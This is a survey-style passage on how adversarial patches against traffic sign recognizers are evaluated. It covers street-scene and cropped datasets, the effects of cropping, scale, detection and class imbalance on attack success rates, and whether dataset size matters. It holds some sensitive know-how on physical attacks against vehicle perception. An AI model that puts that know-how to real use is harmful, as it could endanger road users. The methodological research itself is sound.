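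Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, lists a type, a box and a pixel mask for every sign in TT100K, so the dataset has both things that a patch benchmark needs. But all its images are from China and from one camera set-up, and Ertler and colleagues note that its labels cover only standard circular and triangular signs. A benchmark built on it would therefore test a narrower range of signs and conditions than one built on Vistas. TT100K also seems easier than MTSD. The two-stage system that reached an mAP of 81.8% on MTSD reached 89.9% on TT100K, or 95.7% when both stages were first trained on MTSD.

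COCO's everyday photographs include some street scenes, but its only traffic sign class is the stop sign. Many ready-made detectors are already trained to detect COCO's classes, so the dataset is convenient for a quick attack on stop signs. These detectors have no class for speed limit signs, so an attacker can only make them miss the stop sign or report it as something other than a traffic sign. A successful attack on COCO is therefore no evidence that a detector can be made to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the error that made sign attacks famous.

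The table compares the four datasets made for street scenes. For MTSD, it covers only the fully annotated photographs.

| | MTSD | Mapillary Vistas | TT100K | GTSDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019, enlarged 2020 | 2017, new labels 2021 | 2016, new labels 2021 | 2013 |
| Images | 52,453 | 25,000 | 100,000, about 10,000 with signs | 900 |
| Labelled signs | 257,541, about 88,000 with a type | 174,541 in the 20,000 images with public labels | 26,349 | 1,206 |
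| Sign types | 400 | None, only front and back | 221 in the 2016 labels | 43 |
| Marking of signs | Boxes | Outlines | Boxes and outlines | Boxes |
| Resolution | 1 to over 16 megapixels | 2 to over 22 megapixels | 2048×2048 pixels | 1360×800 pixels |
| Region | Worldwide | Worldwide | China | Around Bochum, Germany |
| Each physical sign appears once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one known exception |

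Other papers give different figures for some of these entries. Ertler and colleagues list 852 signs for GTSDB, probably because they count only public labels and GTSDB's creators had kept the test labels secret. They also report that some physical signs appear more than once in GTSDB, although Houben's group know of only one. For TT100K, the original paper gives a rounded figure of 30,000 signs, while the table uses Ertler's count of the public labels.

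### A return to crops in 2026

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-1M, which merges GTSRB, LISA, TT100K, MTSD and many other sources into 454 sign types. Its images are cropped to the signs, so it adds no street scenes and can test only classifiers. The 1,267,558 images include altered copies that enlarged the collection by about 30%, so the number of original crops is probably just under a million.

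TS-1M has far more variety than GTSRB, and it includes separate tests for rare sign types, for crops smaller than 30×30 pixels and for signs from a region left out of training. But its main split between training and test images may be less strict than GTSRB's. Zhao and colleagues keep each image and its altered copies on the same side of the split, but they do not mention doing the same for different frames of one physical sign, such as the 30 frames per sign that come from GTSRB.

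Their overview of older datasets also shows that figures can differ between papers. It lists 127 sign types for TT100K, while Ertler's overview lists 221, and it dates GTSRB to 2013, two years after the competition.

### What the photographs leave out

None of the four street-scene datasets records the physical size of signs. Hingun and colleagues point out that an American stop sign can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, depending on the road, and that Vistas does not contain enough information to tell which. They assume one standard size for each type of sign. The actual size matters because an attacker prints a sticker of a fixed size. A square sticker 10 inches wide covers about 21% of the smallest of these stop signs but only 5% of the largest.

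The labels do not give the distance to the sign either. One can estimate it if the sign faces the camera:

distance = focal length in pixels × real width of the sign ÷ width of the sign in the image

A stop sign that is 40 pixels wide in a photograph taken with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is about 15 metres away if it is a 24-inch sign and 30 metres away if it is a 48-inch sign. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, both distances double. A researcher who knows neither the sign's size nor the focal length can therefore only place the sign between 15 and 61 metres away, and can't tell from the photograph whether an attack on it would work early enough to affect a car's braking.

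Neuhold and colleagues report that most focal lengths in Vistas lie between 25 and 35 mm, but the focal length of a particular photograph can't be determined from that range. GTSDB and TT100K each use a single camera set-up, so sign width in pixels is a more consistent guide to distance in those datasets than in Vistas. Researchers could also add distances to parts of MTSD, because Ertler's group estimated camera and sign positions to create the partial labels.

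These datasets also lack consecutive frames, mostly by design. Neuhold's group chose one view of each scene so that annotators would not label the same things again, and Houben's group wanted more variety than a continuous video offers. This gives the datasets a statistical advantage over GTSRB, because 1,000 labelled signs are about 1,000 different signs. But a car approaching a sign reads it many times, and one correct reading among many wrong ones may be enough for the car to respond properly. A success rate over single photographs cannot show how often an attack would prevent every correct reading.

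MTSD's partially annotated photographs show some signs from several positions, but the photographs of a sign may come from different cars or drives. RTSD, a Russian dataset that Ertler and colleagues include in their overview, is closer to what such a test needs. Its 179,138 video frames contain 104,358 labelled views of 15,630 physical signs, an average of between six and seven views per sign.

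## How does cropping change an attack result?

A two-stage recognizer makes its own crops while the car is driving, as *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes. A study on GTSRB or LISA crops skips this stage and assumes that the system has already found the sign, placed the box well, removed most of the surrounding street and resized the crop to a standard size. It also assumes that every crop shows a type of sign the classifier knows. Each assumption makes some attacks look easier than they are in a whole street image, and some assumptions rule out other attacks altogether.

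### The sign has already been found

Crops cannot test attacks that hide a sign from a detector. To hide a sign, a pattern must push the detector's confidence below its threshold for every sign type at once, whereas a pattern that makes a classifier misread a crop only needs to make one wrong type score higher than the right one.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* tested the same method, which casts a pattern onto the sign with an infrared lamp, on both a classifier of cropped signs and a detector. In digital tests, the attack made a GTSRB classifier misread 90.6% of crops on average, after about 123 queries to the network per image. It hid 98.3% of signs from a YOLOv8 detector trained on Mapillary photographs, after about 56 queries. Crops are therefore not always the easier target, but the two tests also differed in network, images, sign types and goal, so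 they don't isolate the effect of cropping.

A crop test can also overstate how well a misreading attack works. If a conspicuous patch stops the detector from finding the sign, the classifier never receives it. An attacker who wanted the car to read "80 km/h" then fails, even though the same patch might fool the classifier on every crop.

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) puts a detection step in front of a GTSRB classifier. It detects signs without a neural network, by smoothing the image, extracting the edges and applying a circle Hough transform, a classic method for finding edge points that lie on a common circle. The system then crops a square around each circle from the original image, resizes it to 32×32 pixels and passes it to the classifier. If the classifier's confidence is too low, the system discards the crop as a false alarm.

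The classifier classified 98.5% of GTSRB crops correctly, but the whole system had an mAP of only 77.1% on GTSDB's street photographs. Accuracy and mAP are different measures, so having to find the sign doesn't by itself explain the gap. A better comparison is with a second classifier, which scored almost the same on crops (98.66%) but reached an mAP of 81.5% with the same detector. Both classifiers received the same boxes, so the difference of more than four points probably comes from how they handle loose boxes and boxes without a sign, neither of which GTSRB contains.

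For a road test, Sitawarin's group printed two signs for each of three attacks, choosing designs that had done well in simulation. They fixed each sign to a pole and drove towards it from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h. Altered speed limit signs had a success rate of 92.82%, blank discs with graffiti-like shapes 96.51%, and altered company logos 52.50%. The researchers calculated these rates as follows:

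drive-by ASR = frames in which the system reads the chosen type ÷ frames in which it finds the sign

This formula ignores frames in which the detector finds nothing. The approach to the sign takes less than six seconds, and the system processes every fifth frame, or about 34 in total. If it found the sign in 20 of these frames and read it as the chosen type in 18, the success rate would be 90%, although the attack worked in only 53% of the 34 frames. The DARTS rates leave out frames where the detector missed the sign, but they are still better evidence than rates on hand-cut crops because the boxes came from a working detector.

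A different detector may also change the result completely. In 2017, YOLO and Faster R-CNN withstood stop signs made to fool classifiers, according to a survey by Pavlitska and colleagues.

### The box is nearly right

Attack studies usually use crops cut by hand or taken from the annotators' boxes, while a detector's boxes are less exact. Under the usual overlap rule, a box still counts as correct when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. On a sign 90 cm wide, such a box misses a 30 cm strip, which could contain an entire 25 cm patch. The attack would then have no effect, although the classifier might misread the incomplete sign anyway.

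Eykholt's group cropped their laboratory photographs by hand to match the images used to compute the stickers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), another version of their paper, they tested how much the exact crop matters by repeating the evaluation with pseudo-random crops that contained at least most of the sign.

| Network | Chosen type, hand-cut crops | Chosen type, random crops | Any wrong type, random crops |
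|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 60% | 100% |

The targeted success rate fell by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the networks still misclassified nearly all the crops. Moving the crop box usually changed the prediction from one wrong class to another and seldom corrected it. Untargeted success rates measured on neat crops may therefore drop less than targeted ones when a real detector supplies the crops. The evidence is limited because each row describes a single stickered sign and a detector's errors are not random.

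An attacker can also prepare for inexact boxes. Sitawarin and colleagues compared two attacks on 1,000 GTSRB test images. A standard attack, computed for one fixed view of each sign, succeeded on 97.91% of the images, but only on 46.74% when the researchers randomly varied the perspective, brightness and size. Their own attack, designed for such variations, fell only from 99.07% to 95.50%. Testing only on fixed crops would have made the two attacks look almost equal, although one was about twice as successful once the view changed.

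### The background is gone

A GTSRB crop includes a border of background around the sign. If the border adds 10% of the sign's width on each side, a round sign fills only about 55% of a square crop. An attack that may alter every pixel can also change the background in the remaining 45%, which an attacker on a street cannot do.

Cropping also removes surroundings that a detector may rely on. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), the group that tested standard detectors, showed this on unaltered signs in an earlier paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They ran a YOLO detector on 100 stop-sign photographs taken from a car, and then on close crops of the same signs. They also attacked both versions with three methods that alter the whole image. The table gives the share of stop signs the detector still recognized.

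| Image | Whole photograph | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30% | 11% |
| Attack in one large step | 8% | 0% |
| Attack in many small steps | 0% | 0% |
| L-BFGS, a search for a small change | 6% | 3% |

Even without an attack, the detector recognized far fewer signs in the crops. Many of the signs were distant or badly lit, and enlarging a crop cannot improve a poor image. But the detector also missed signs that it had recognized in the whole photograph, so Lu and colleagues concluded that it used the background. When they printed the unaltered crops and photographed the prints from half a metre, which gave the signs a background again, the recognition rate rose to 65%.

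The researchers expected attacks to be stronger on crops, because the whole alteration then falls on the sign. The results of the one-step attack support this. After it, 8 of 30 previously recognizable signs were still recognizable in the whole photographs, but none of 11 were in the crops. After the L-BFGS attack, the counts were 6 of 30 and 3 of 11, which is no evidence that crops were easier to attack. They also computed a new alteration for each version, so the experiment doesn't show whether one fixed pattern works better with or without the background.

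### The scale is always the same

A sign in a camera image grows as the car approaches, but a classifier receives every sign at nearly the same size. The page for Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset* (2011), a set of Swedish road images, gives figures that show what this does to a patch. With the university's 1.3-megapixel camera, a motorway speed sign 90 cm wide spans about 50 pixels at 30 metres. A patch 25 cm wide on that sign then spans:

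50 × 25 ÷ 90 ≈ 14 pixels

At 60 metres the sign and the patch are half as wide in the image, so the patch spans about 7 pixels. Now suppose the system cuts out the sign with a border of 10% on each side and resizes the crop to 32×32 pixels. The crop is 1.2 times as wide as the sign, so the patch spans:

32 × 25 ÷ (1.2 × 90) ≈ 7.4 pixels

The distance does not appear in this formula, so the patch has the same width in every crop.

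| Distance | Sign in camera image | Patch in camera image | Crop before resizing | Patch in 32×32 crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 100 pixels | 28 pixels | 120 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| 30 m | 50 pixels | 14 pixels | 60 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| 60 m | 25 pixels | 7 pixels | 30 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| 120 m | 12.5 pixels | 3.5 pixels | 15 pixels | 7.4 pixels |

(GTSRB's minimum border of 5 pixels makes the crops of small signs slightly looser. At 60 metres, the patch would span about 6.3 pixels.)

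Resizing restores the patch's size but not its detail. At 120 metres the camera records the patch with about 12 pixels, which resizing spreads over about 55. Each pixel of the 32×32 crop corresponds to a square about 3.4 cm wide on the sign, but each camera pixel at 120 metres covers a square about 7.2 cm wide. The camera therefore blends roughly four of the pattern's squares into one. A researcher who inserts the pattern digitally after resizing avoids this loss, and so tests a patch that is sharper than this camera could record at that distance.

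Some studies leave out small signs. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) used only GTSRB images of at least 90×90 pixels, excluding smaller ones as "too small to attack". The Swedish camera would have to be within about 20 metres of a 90 cm sign to capture it at that size. This selection is reasonable for testing a defence against clearly visible patches, but the results apply only to nearby signs.

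Tests with real cameras show that distance can help or hurt an attack, even when the researchers crop the photographs afterwards. In *The Outline of Deception*, the attack succeeded less often as distance increased, though the signs were printed on A4 paper and so lost detail sooner than full-size signs would. The attack in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) was also weaker at a distance, because the stripes were blurred and the attacker's light was fainter. The rate of wrong readings was at most 77.6% when the camera first picked up the sign, and it rose as the vehicle came closer. But in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, one of the two networks was harder to fool at 5 metres than at 10 to 20 metres.

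How fine the pattern is may explain some of these differences. Lu and colleagues photographed printed signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A fine pattern computed against the detector cut recognition to 45% of the rate for unaltered signs at 0.5 metres, but only to 96% of that rate at 1.5 metres. A coarser pattern computed against a classifier worked better from further away, with rates of 70% at 0.5 metres and 23% at 1.5 metres.

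An attacker must choose which distances to prepare for. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this choice in simulation with the RP2 attack on YOLO v2. A pattern computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the stop sign in 68.3% of cases at 10 to 15 metres and 81.1% at 15 to 20 metres. When they computed it for signs of 30 to 416 pixels, these rates fell to 0% and 1%, although the pattern worked much better within 5 metres. A test at a fixed 32×32 pixels cannot show this trade-off because every sign has the same size.

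The mix of sign sizes also affects the result. Wang's group show that at constant speed, the number of frames in which a sign is *s* pixels wide is proportional to 1/*s*². A car therefore records twice as many frames between 60 and 30 metres from the sign as between 30 and 15 metres. Earlier attacks treated all sizes as equally common, which gives too much weight to large, nearby signs.

Whole images can distort a success rate as well. Wang and colleagues filmed a printed stop sign with an RP2 pattern in nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 metres, and YOLO v2 missed it in 71.2% of frames on average. But beyond 20 metres the detector never found the unaltered sign either, and between 10 and 20 metres it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The pattern reduced detection only within 10 metres, where the detector found the unaltered sign in every frame but missed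 the altered one in 41.8% of frames at 4 to 5 metres and 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Most of the 71.2% therefore reflects the detector's short range. Crops largely avoid this error because classifiers classify almost all unaltered crops correctly.

### The classifier must choose a known type

A sign classifier assigns a sign type to every image, even one without a traffic sign. Sitawarin and colleagues exploited this with logos and blank signs that do not belong to any type. The classifier's labels for unaltered logos changed from view to view and mostly had low confidence, so a system can filter these logos out. The researchers then computed small changes to seven logos, targeting 20 sign types with each. The classifier assigned the intended type in 85.71% of the 140 cases, with an average confidence of 97.5%.

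A standard test on GTSRB would not reveal this attack, because all the images in GTSRB show real signs. Adding crops of logos would reveal part of it. But the attack also requires the detector to find the logo in a street scene, which a test on crops doesn't check. In DARTS this was fairly easy, because the detector searched for circles and some logos are round. A detector trained on real signs might not detect them.

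The forced choice can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose a patch lowers the classifier's confidence in "stop" from 99% to 40%, but no other type scores higher. A crop test still counts the sign as correctly read. But a system like DARTS, which discards classifications below a confidence threshold, could miss the stop sign at this second stage even though its detector had found it.

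### No controlled comparison found

The cleanest way to measure the effect of cropping would be to put the same patch on a set of signs, photograph them in the street, and run the same classifier twice, once on the annotators' boxes and once on a detector's. The difference in attack success rate would be the effect of the detection step. Blurring or replacing the street around the signs would then show how much the detector depends on the background.

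A limited search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no study with this design. The near-infrared tests from that period come closest, but they change the network and the attacker's goal as well as the images. The older experiments each address part of the question. Eykholt's group varied the crop, and Lu's group ran one detector with and without the background. These experiments show that cropping can change a success rate by tens of percentage points, but they don't provide a factor for converting a success rate on crops into one on street images.

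### Why crops are still useful

If a whole system fails on a patched sign, the fault may lie with the detector, the bounding box or the classifier. A test on crops isolates the classifier, so it is better for comparing two classifiers or two ways of training one. It also takes much less computation, because a 32×32 crop has 1,024 pixels, while a TT100K photograph has about 4.2 million. Even on crops, each DARTS example took about a minute to compute.

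Crops also make it easy to vary one thing at a time. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) increased the attacked share of each traffic sign image from 0% to 25%, and the accuracy of an undefended classifier fell from 98.38% to 22.47%. The accuracy of a classifier trained on images partly covered by adversarial rectangles fell less, from 94.69% to 58.71%. In street photographs, differences in distance and lighting would have made this pattern harder to see.

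The fixed scale helps certified defences, which aim to prove that no patch up to a given size can change the classifier's answer. The proof must cover every possible position of the patch. A 7×7 pixel patch has 676 possible positions in a 32×32 crop, while a 14×14 patch has about 4.1 million in a TT100K photograph. In the Swedish example, the 25 cm patch is about 7 pixels wide in the crop at every distance, so a proof for a single patch size, such as 8×8 pixels to leave a small margin, would cover the whole approach to the sign. The proof would still depend on the detector finding the sign, and it would apply only to crops that are classified correctly without the patch.

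## Are recognizers trained on less data easier to attack?

Pavlitska and colleagues trained eight network designs on each of GTSRB and LISA, two datasets of small cropped sign images. They had 39,209 training images from GTSRB but only about 5,470 from LISA. When they printed attacked stop signs and filmed them, most of the attacks worked far better on the networks trained on LISA. They believe this is because LISA is smaller. If they are right, many published success rates partly reflect a shortage of training images, which a carmaker could fix by collecting more.

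### The same eight designs on both datasets

Three of the eight designs, LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN, come from work on traffic signs. The other five are general-purpose image networks. All eight were trained for 100 passes over the training images with the same settings. The table gives their accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Design | Parameters | LISA, 16 types | GTSRB, 43 types |
|---|---|---|---|
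| LISA-CNN | 0.7 million | 99.71% | 98.13% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 16.6 million | 99.78% | 98.91% |
| CNN-STN | 0.9 million | 99.85% | 99.43% |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 99.85% | 99.18% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 99.71% | 98.36% |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 million | 99.63% | 98.09% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 99.34% | 98.73% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.3 million | 99.27% | 96.06% |

The group used two attacks, each with two steps. The attacker first computes an alteration of the whole sign face, with a penalty that concentrates it in a few places. The places where the alteration is strongest become a mask. The attacker then computes the final pattern inside the mask while randomly rotating, shifting and recolouring the image, so that the pattern still works when the view changes. The inconspicuous attack penalizes colour, which leaves grey marks that look like dirt or graffiti. The visible attack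 drops this penalty in the second step, so its patterns can be brightly coloured.

The researchers computed a separate pattern for each network but printed patterns only for the three traffic sign designs. The table shows how often each network classified the filmed stop sign as the attacker's chosen type. The last row is a simple average of the three rates above it.

| Design | Inconspicuous, LISA | Inconspicuous, GTSRB | Visible, LISA | Visible, GTSRB |
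|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 1.71% | 100% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% | 2.71% | 61.0% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50.7% | 1.5% | 53.7% | 47.9% |

For the inconspicuous attack, the gap between the datasets is very large. For the visible attack it almost disappears on average, because CNN-STN resisted on LISA and failed completely on GTSRB. (The paper's text says that the attacks on CNN-STN worked in three of four printed cases, but its table shows success in only one.)

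CNN-STN's two zeros on LISA may not mean that the network was robust. In the digital test of the visible attack, it gave the attacker's chosen answer with 99.99% confidence. But the patterns computed against it were almost invisible, and Pavlitska's group suggest that this is why they failed once printed. Printing and photographing a sign can easily erase such faint marks.

The comparison uses only 12 altered prints of one type of sign. LISA networks were easier to attack in four of the six pairs, equally easy in one and harder in one. If the dataset made no difference, LISA networks would still be easier to attack in at least four of the five unequal pairs about 19% of the time.

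### Other differences between the two tests

Both the number of training images and the number of training steps changed with the dataset. Every network went through its training images 100 times, so a GTSRB network took about seven times as many steps, roughly 61,000 compared with 8,600. Training longer on the same images could change how a network responds to an attack, even if adding images would not.

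The number of sign types also matters. A network that misclassifies a stop sign can give any of 42 wrong answers when there are 43 types, but only 15 when there are 16, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one specific wrong answer. The targeted success rate could therefore be lower on GTSRB even if the networks made just as many errors. Pavlitska and colleagues mention both GTSRB's larger number of types and its larger number of images when they discuss the digital tests.

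The attacker also has to choose the target type from the dataset's own list. Attacks on the LISA networks had to make them classify a stop sign as an American "speed limit 45" sign, which is a white rectangle, and attacks on the GTSRB networks had to make them classify it as a German sign. One of these errors may be easier to cause than the other.

The images also differ. Møgelmose and colleagues describe the original LISA images as mostly low in resolution, with some in greyscale, while all GTSRB images are in colour. A network trained partly on grey images might rely more on patterns of light and dark, and the inconspicuous attack changes only those patterns. This is speculation, but it is consistent with the gap being largest for that attack.

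Another problem is that the GTSRB networks often misclassified the signs in the digital tests before any attack, even though they classify 96% to 99% of test images correctly. The stop sign image seems to come from Zhong and colleagues, who also supplied the cropped LISA set, so it may not look like the stop signs in GTSRB. The printed-sign rates count only frames classified as the attacker's chosen sign. LISA-CNN trained on GTSRB has a rate of 1.71%, but it may not have recognized a stop sign in the other 98% of frames.

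Finally, the same training settings may suit some combinations of design and dataset better than others. GTSRB-CNN has about 3,000 parameters per LISA training image, but only about 420 per GTSRB training image.

### General-purpose networks trained on the same few images

Training on a small dataset is not enough to make a network easy to attack. Pavlitska and colleagues report that two of the eight LISA networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted both attacks in the digital tests. The general-purpose networks mostly gave the attacker's answer with less confidence than the networks designed for traffic signs did.

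The paper names ResNet18 and EfficientNet as exceptions that were vulnerable. On LISA, ResNet18 classified the attacked stop sign as "speed limit 45" with 31% confidence under the inconspicuous attack and 89% under the visible one. DenseNet made the same error with 35% and 90% confidence, although the text does not list it as an exception. LISA-CNN's confidence was 95% and 99%.

MobileNetV2 resisted the attacks and is as accurate on LISA as LISA-CNN, so resistance did not require lower accuracy. Size alone does not explain it either, because ShuffleNetV2, which also resisted, has 2.3 million parameters and is much smaller than the vulnerable GTSRB-CNN. The choice of design thus made a large difference while the amount of data stayed the same. But the group attacked all the networks with the same settings, and other settings might have worked better on the two that resisted. The group also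 printed no patterns for the general-purpose networks, so nobody knows whether the ranking would hold in front of a camera.

### How many different signs the images show

The sevenfold difference in training images overstates how much more varied GTSRB is. Stallkamp and colleagues took 30 images of each physical sign, so the 39,209 training images show only about 1,307 signs, or 30 signs per type on average.

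The test set also has few distinct signs. Its 12,630 images show 421 signs, so a network that misclassifies every image of one sign loses 0.24 percentage points of accuracy. CNN-STN beats ResNet18 on GTSRB by 0.25 points, about the difference one difficult sign could make.

LISA also contains repeated views. Its makers labelled every fifth frame of their videos. TensorBay, a software toolkit for managing datasets, shows part of LISA's file listing, where images 10, 11 and 12 come from the same "keep right" clip. But LISA's official page does not give the number of physical signs, so one can only work out what different averages would imply:

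physical signs = 6,834 crops ÷ average number of crops per sign

If the cropped LISA set has about five crops per sign, it shows about as many different signs as GTSRB's training set, and more signs per type because it has 16 types instead of 43. If it has 20 crops per sign, it shows only about 340 signs. Whether LISA is really the smaller dataset therefore depends on the number of crops per sign, which its users would have to count themselves.

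### When the same sign is in both training and test data

Repeated views cause a second problem when researchers split a dataset. If they assign each image at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, a test image of a sign with *k* images has at least one other image of that sign in the training data with a probability of about:

1 − 0.2^(*k* − 1)

If a random 80% of the images are used for training and the rest for testing, the chance that the training set contains another image of the same physical sign as a test image is 80% for a sign with two images, 96% for three and more than 99% for five. The test then largely measures whether the network recognizes signs it has already trained on, a problem called leakage.

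GTSRB's creators avoided leakage between training and test sets by keeping each track together. They pointed out that earlier sign studies, including one with about 36,000 Spanish sign images, had not made clear whether their training and test sets were independent. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) avoided leakage in a dataset of 13,239 signs by grouping all images taken within 50 metres of each other and assigning each group to either the training set or the test set. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends keeping whole image sequences together for railway signals.

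Licence plate research shows how common leakage can be. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) found that, in one widely used dataset, 46.9% of test images under one standard split and 67.6% under another showed a vehicle and plate that also appeared in the training data. In a much larger dataset, the figure was 19.1%.

Pavlitska's group do not mention grouping LISA's images by sign, so leakage may partly explain why all eight designs scored higher on LISA than on GTSRB. LISA also has fewer sign types to choose from, which would raise scores too.

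Leakage probably makes attacks look weaker. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) attacked a network trained on German traffic signs and measured each test image's distance from its five nearest training images in the network's internal representation. Attacks succeeded much more often on images far from the training data. Test images that closely resemble training images should therefore be harder to attack, so leakage cannot explain why LISA networks seemed more vulnerable. Leakage also matters little for the printed signs, which were new to all the networks.

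### Why learning to resist attacks takes more data

To isolate the effect of dataset size, a researcher could train the same network on all, half and a quarter of GTSRB, keeping the sign types, the number of training steps and the attack the same. Removing whole tracks would show the effect of fewer signs, and removing images from every track would show the effect of fewer views of each sign. A limited search found no such experiment with traffic signs. The nearest evidence comes from theory and work on other kinds of images.

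Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial task with two classes of data points. Each point has *d* coordinates, and each coordinate gives a weak, noisy hint about the class. One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that is 99% accurate, because the many weak hints add up. But an attacker who can shift every coordinate by up to ε can cancel the hints. For shifts above a certain size, the number of examples needed to resist this attacker grows roughly as:

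ε² × √*d*

No learning method can do much better than this. A 32×32 colour crop has 3,072 values, so √*d* is about 55. The full formula contains unknown constants, so a robust sign classifier does not necessarily need 55 times as much data.

The amount of data needed also depends on the task. In a second task, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, so a classifier can remove the attacker's small changes by rounding each value first, and one example is again enough. Traffic signs might be more like this task because they have only a few flat colours, but shade and glare produce many intermediate values in photographs.

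The researchers also trained networks on different fractions of real image datasets, using adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images as the network learns. On photographs of house numbers, as the training set grew, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved a stronger result. For any number of training examples, they constructed tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an ordinary accurate one is easy to learn. Yet on these tasks, every learning method produces classifiers that are barely better than guessing under attack. One tiny feature reveals the correct class, but an attacker can easily erase it. The large features also determine the class, but through a rule too complicated to learn from the examples.

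They then trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and kept total computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under any attack up to a given strength. More computation without more data helped much less.

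If the same rate held for traffic signs, a sevenfold increase in data would make a difference of about 14 points. For the inconspicuous attack, LISA-CNN's success rates on the two datasets differ by 98 points and GTSRB-CNN's by 49. This comparison is rough because Prach and Lampert studied very small changes to the whole image rather than printed patterns. Still, it suggests that dataset size alone is unlikely to explain these gaps.

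*MultiRobustBench* (2023) compared defended networks and found that extra training data improved robustness against most attacks, but not against three that warp the image or change its colours. Against two of these, robustness fell markedly. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) used only 500 CIFAR-10 images and attacks on patches of 2×2 pixels, and found that adversarially trained networks made more errors under attack than ordinary ones. With enough data, they made fewer. A defence that fails on LISA's rarer signs might therefore work with more images of them.

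The amount of training data can also affect accuracy on unaltered images. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for two artificial tasks that more data can widen the gap in this accuracy between adversarially trained and ordinary models before beginning to narrow it.

### Ordinary networks may gain much less

The theory is about networks trained to resist attacks, but Pavlitska's group trained all eight designs in the ordinary way. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using fragile features that help it classify the training images.

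For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), researchers altered images slightly so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled each image with the wrong answer. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. More images of the same kind would contain the same fragile features, so training on them would not necessarily make an ordinary network harder to attack.

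The best measurement for large, mostly ordinary networks suggests that more training data makes them slightly harder to attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks required no knowledge of the network and included coloured geometric masks, pasted objects and image noise. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3.2 points lower, while a tenfold increase in network size was associated with a rate 13.4 points lower. Networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, so part of the 3.2 points may be an effect of size.

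At that rate, seven times as much data would lower the success rate by less than three points. The effect could be larger for patterns computed against a particular network, and for datasets as small as LISA, which is far below the tested range.

Zimmerli and colleagues also found that the choice of images mattered more than their number. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected set of images, and two networks trained on about 155 times as much data only came close to it. This suggests that adding new signs filmed in new places would improve sign datasets more than adding frames of the same signs.

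### The claim that LISA is harder

Tadessa and colleagues call LISA "more challenging" than GTSRB because its signs vary more within each type and its images are noisier. But Pavlitska's group describes GTSRB as the more complex dataset because it has more images and sign types.

Tadessa's paper does not test the claim. It reports no results on GTSRB, and the work it cites for the claim is about recognizing licence plates. Its network's low accuracy on unaltered LISA signs is weak evidence, because the network had to distinguish all 47 types, some of them rare, and was trained for only 10 passes through the images. All eight of Pavlitska's networks, trained on 16 common types for 100 passes, scored above 99%. LISA can therefore be harder or easier than GTSRB, depending on which signs the researchers keep and how they train.

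A dataset that is hard to classify may still be easy to attack. If LISA's images are noisier, a network may learn less reliable ways to tell its signs apart, and a small pattern could change its answer more easily. Tadessa's results fit this explanation. A strong attack that altered every pixel in 10 small steps cut accuracy from 84.93% to 12.40% at its weakest setting and to 4.21% at its strongest. But without results from the same attack on a GTSRB network, we can't tell whether LISA is the reason.

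## How do class imbalance and the choice of classes affect the numbers?

LISA contains 1,821 stop signs but only two "speed limit 55" signs, as Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) report in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*. Two images are too few to train and test a network on a sign type. Most attack studies therefore leave out LISA's rarer types, but they differ in which types they exclude, so two papers that report "results on LISA" may have run quite different tests.

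### How uneven the datasets are

Stop signs make up 23% of LISA's 7,855 labelled signs, and pedestrian crossing signs another 14%. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition*, kept only the types with more than 40 images. This left 26 of the 47 types but 7,505 of the signs, so the other 21 types have only 350 signs in total.

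GTSRB is more balanced than LISA because its organizers discarded every sign type with fewer than nine physical signs. In its official training set, the smallest types have 210 images each and the largest, the 50 km/h speed limit, has 2,250. The ratio is about 11 to 1, compared with about 910 to 1 in LISA. But GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, so a type with 210 training images includes only seven different signs.

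### Several datasets called LISA

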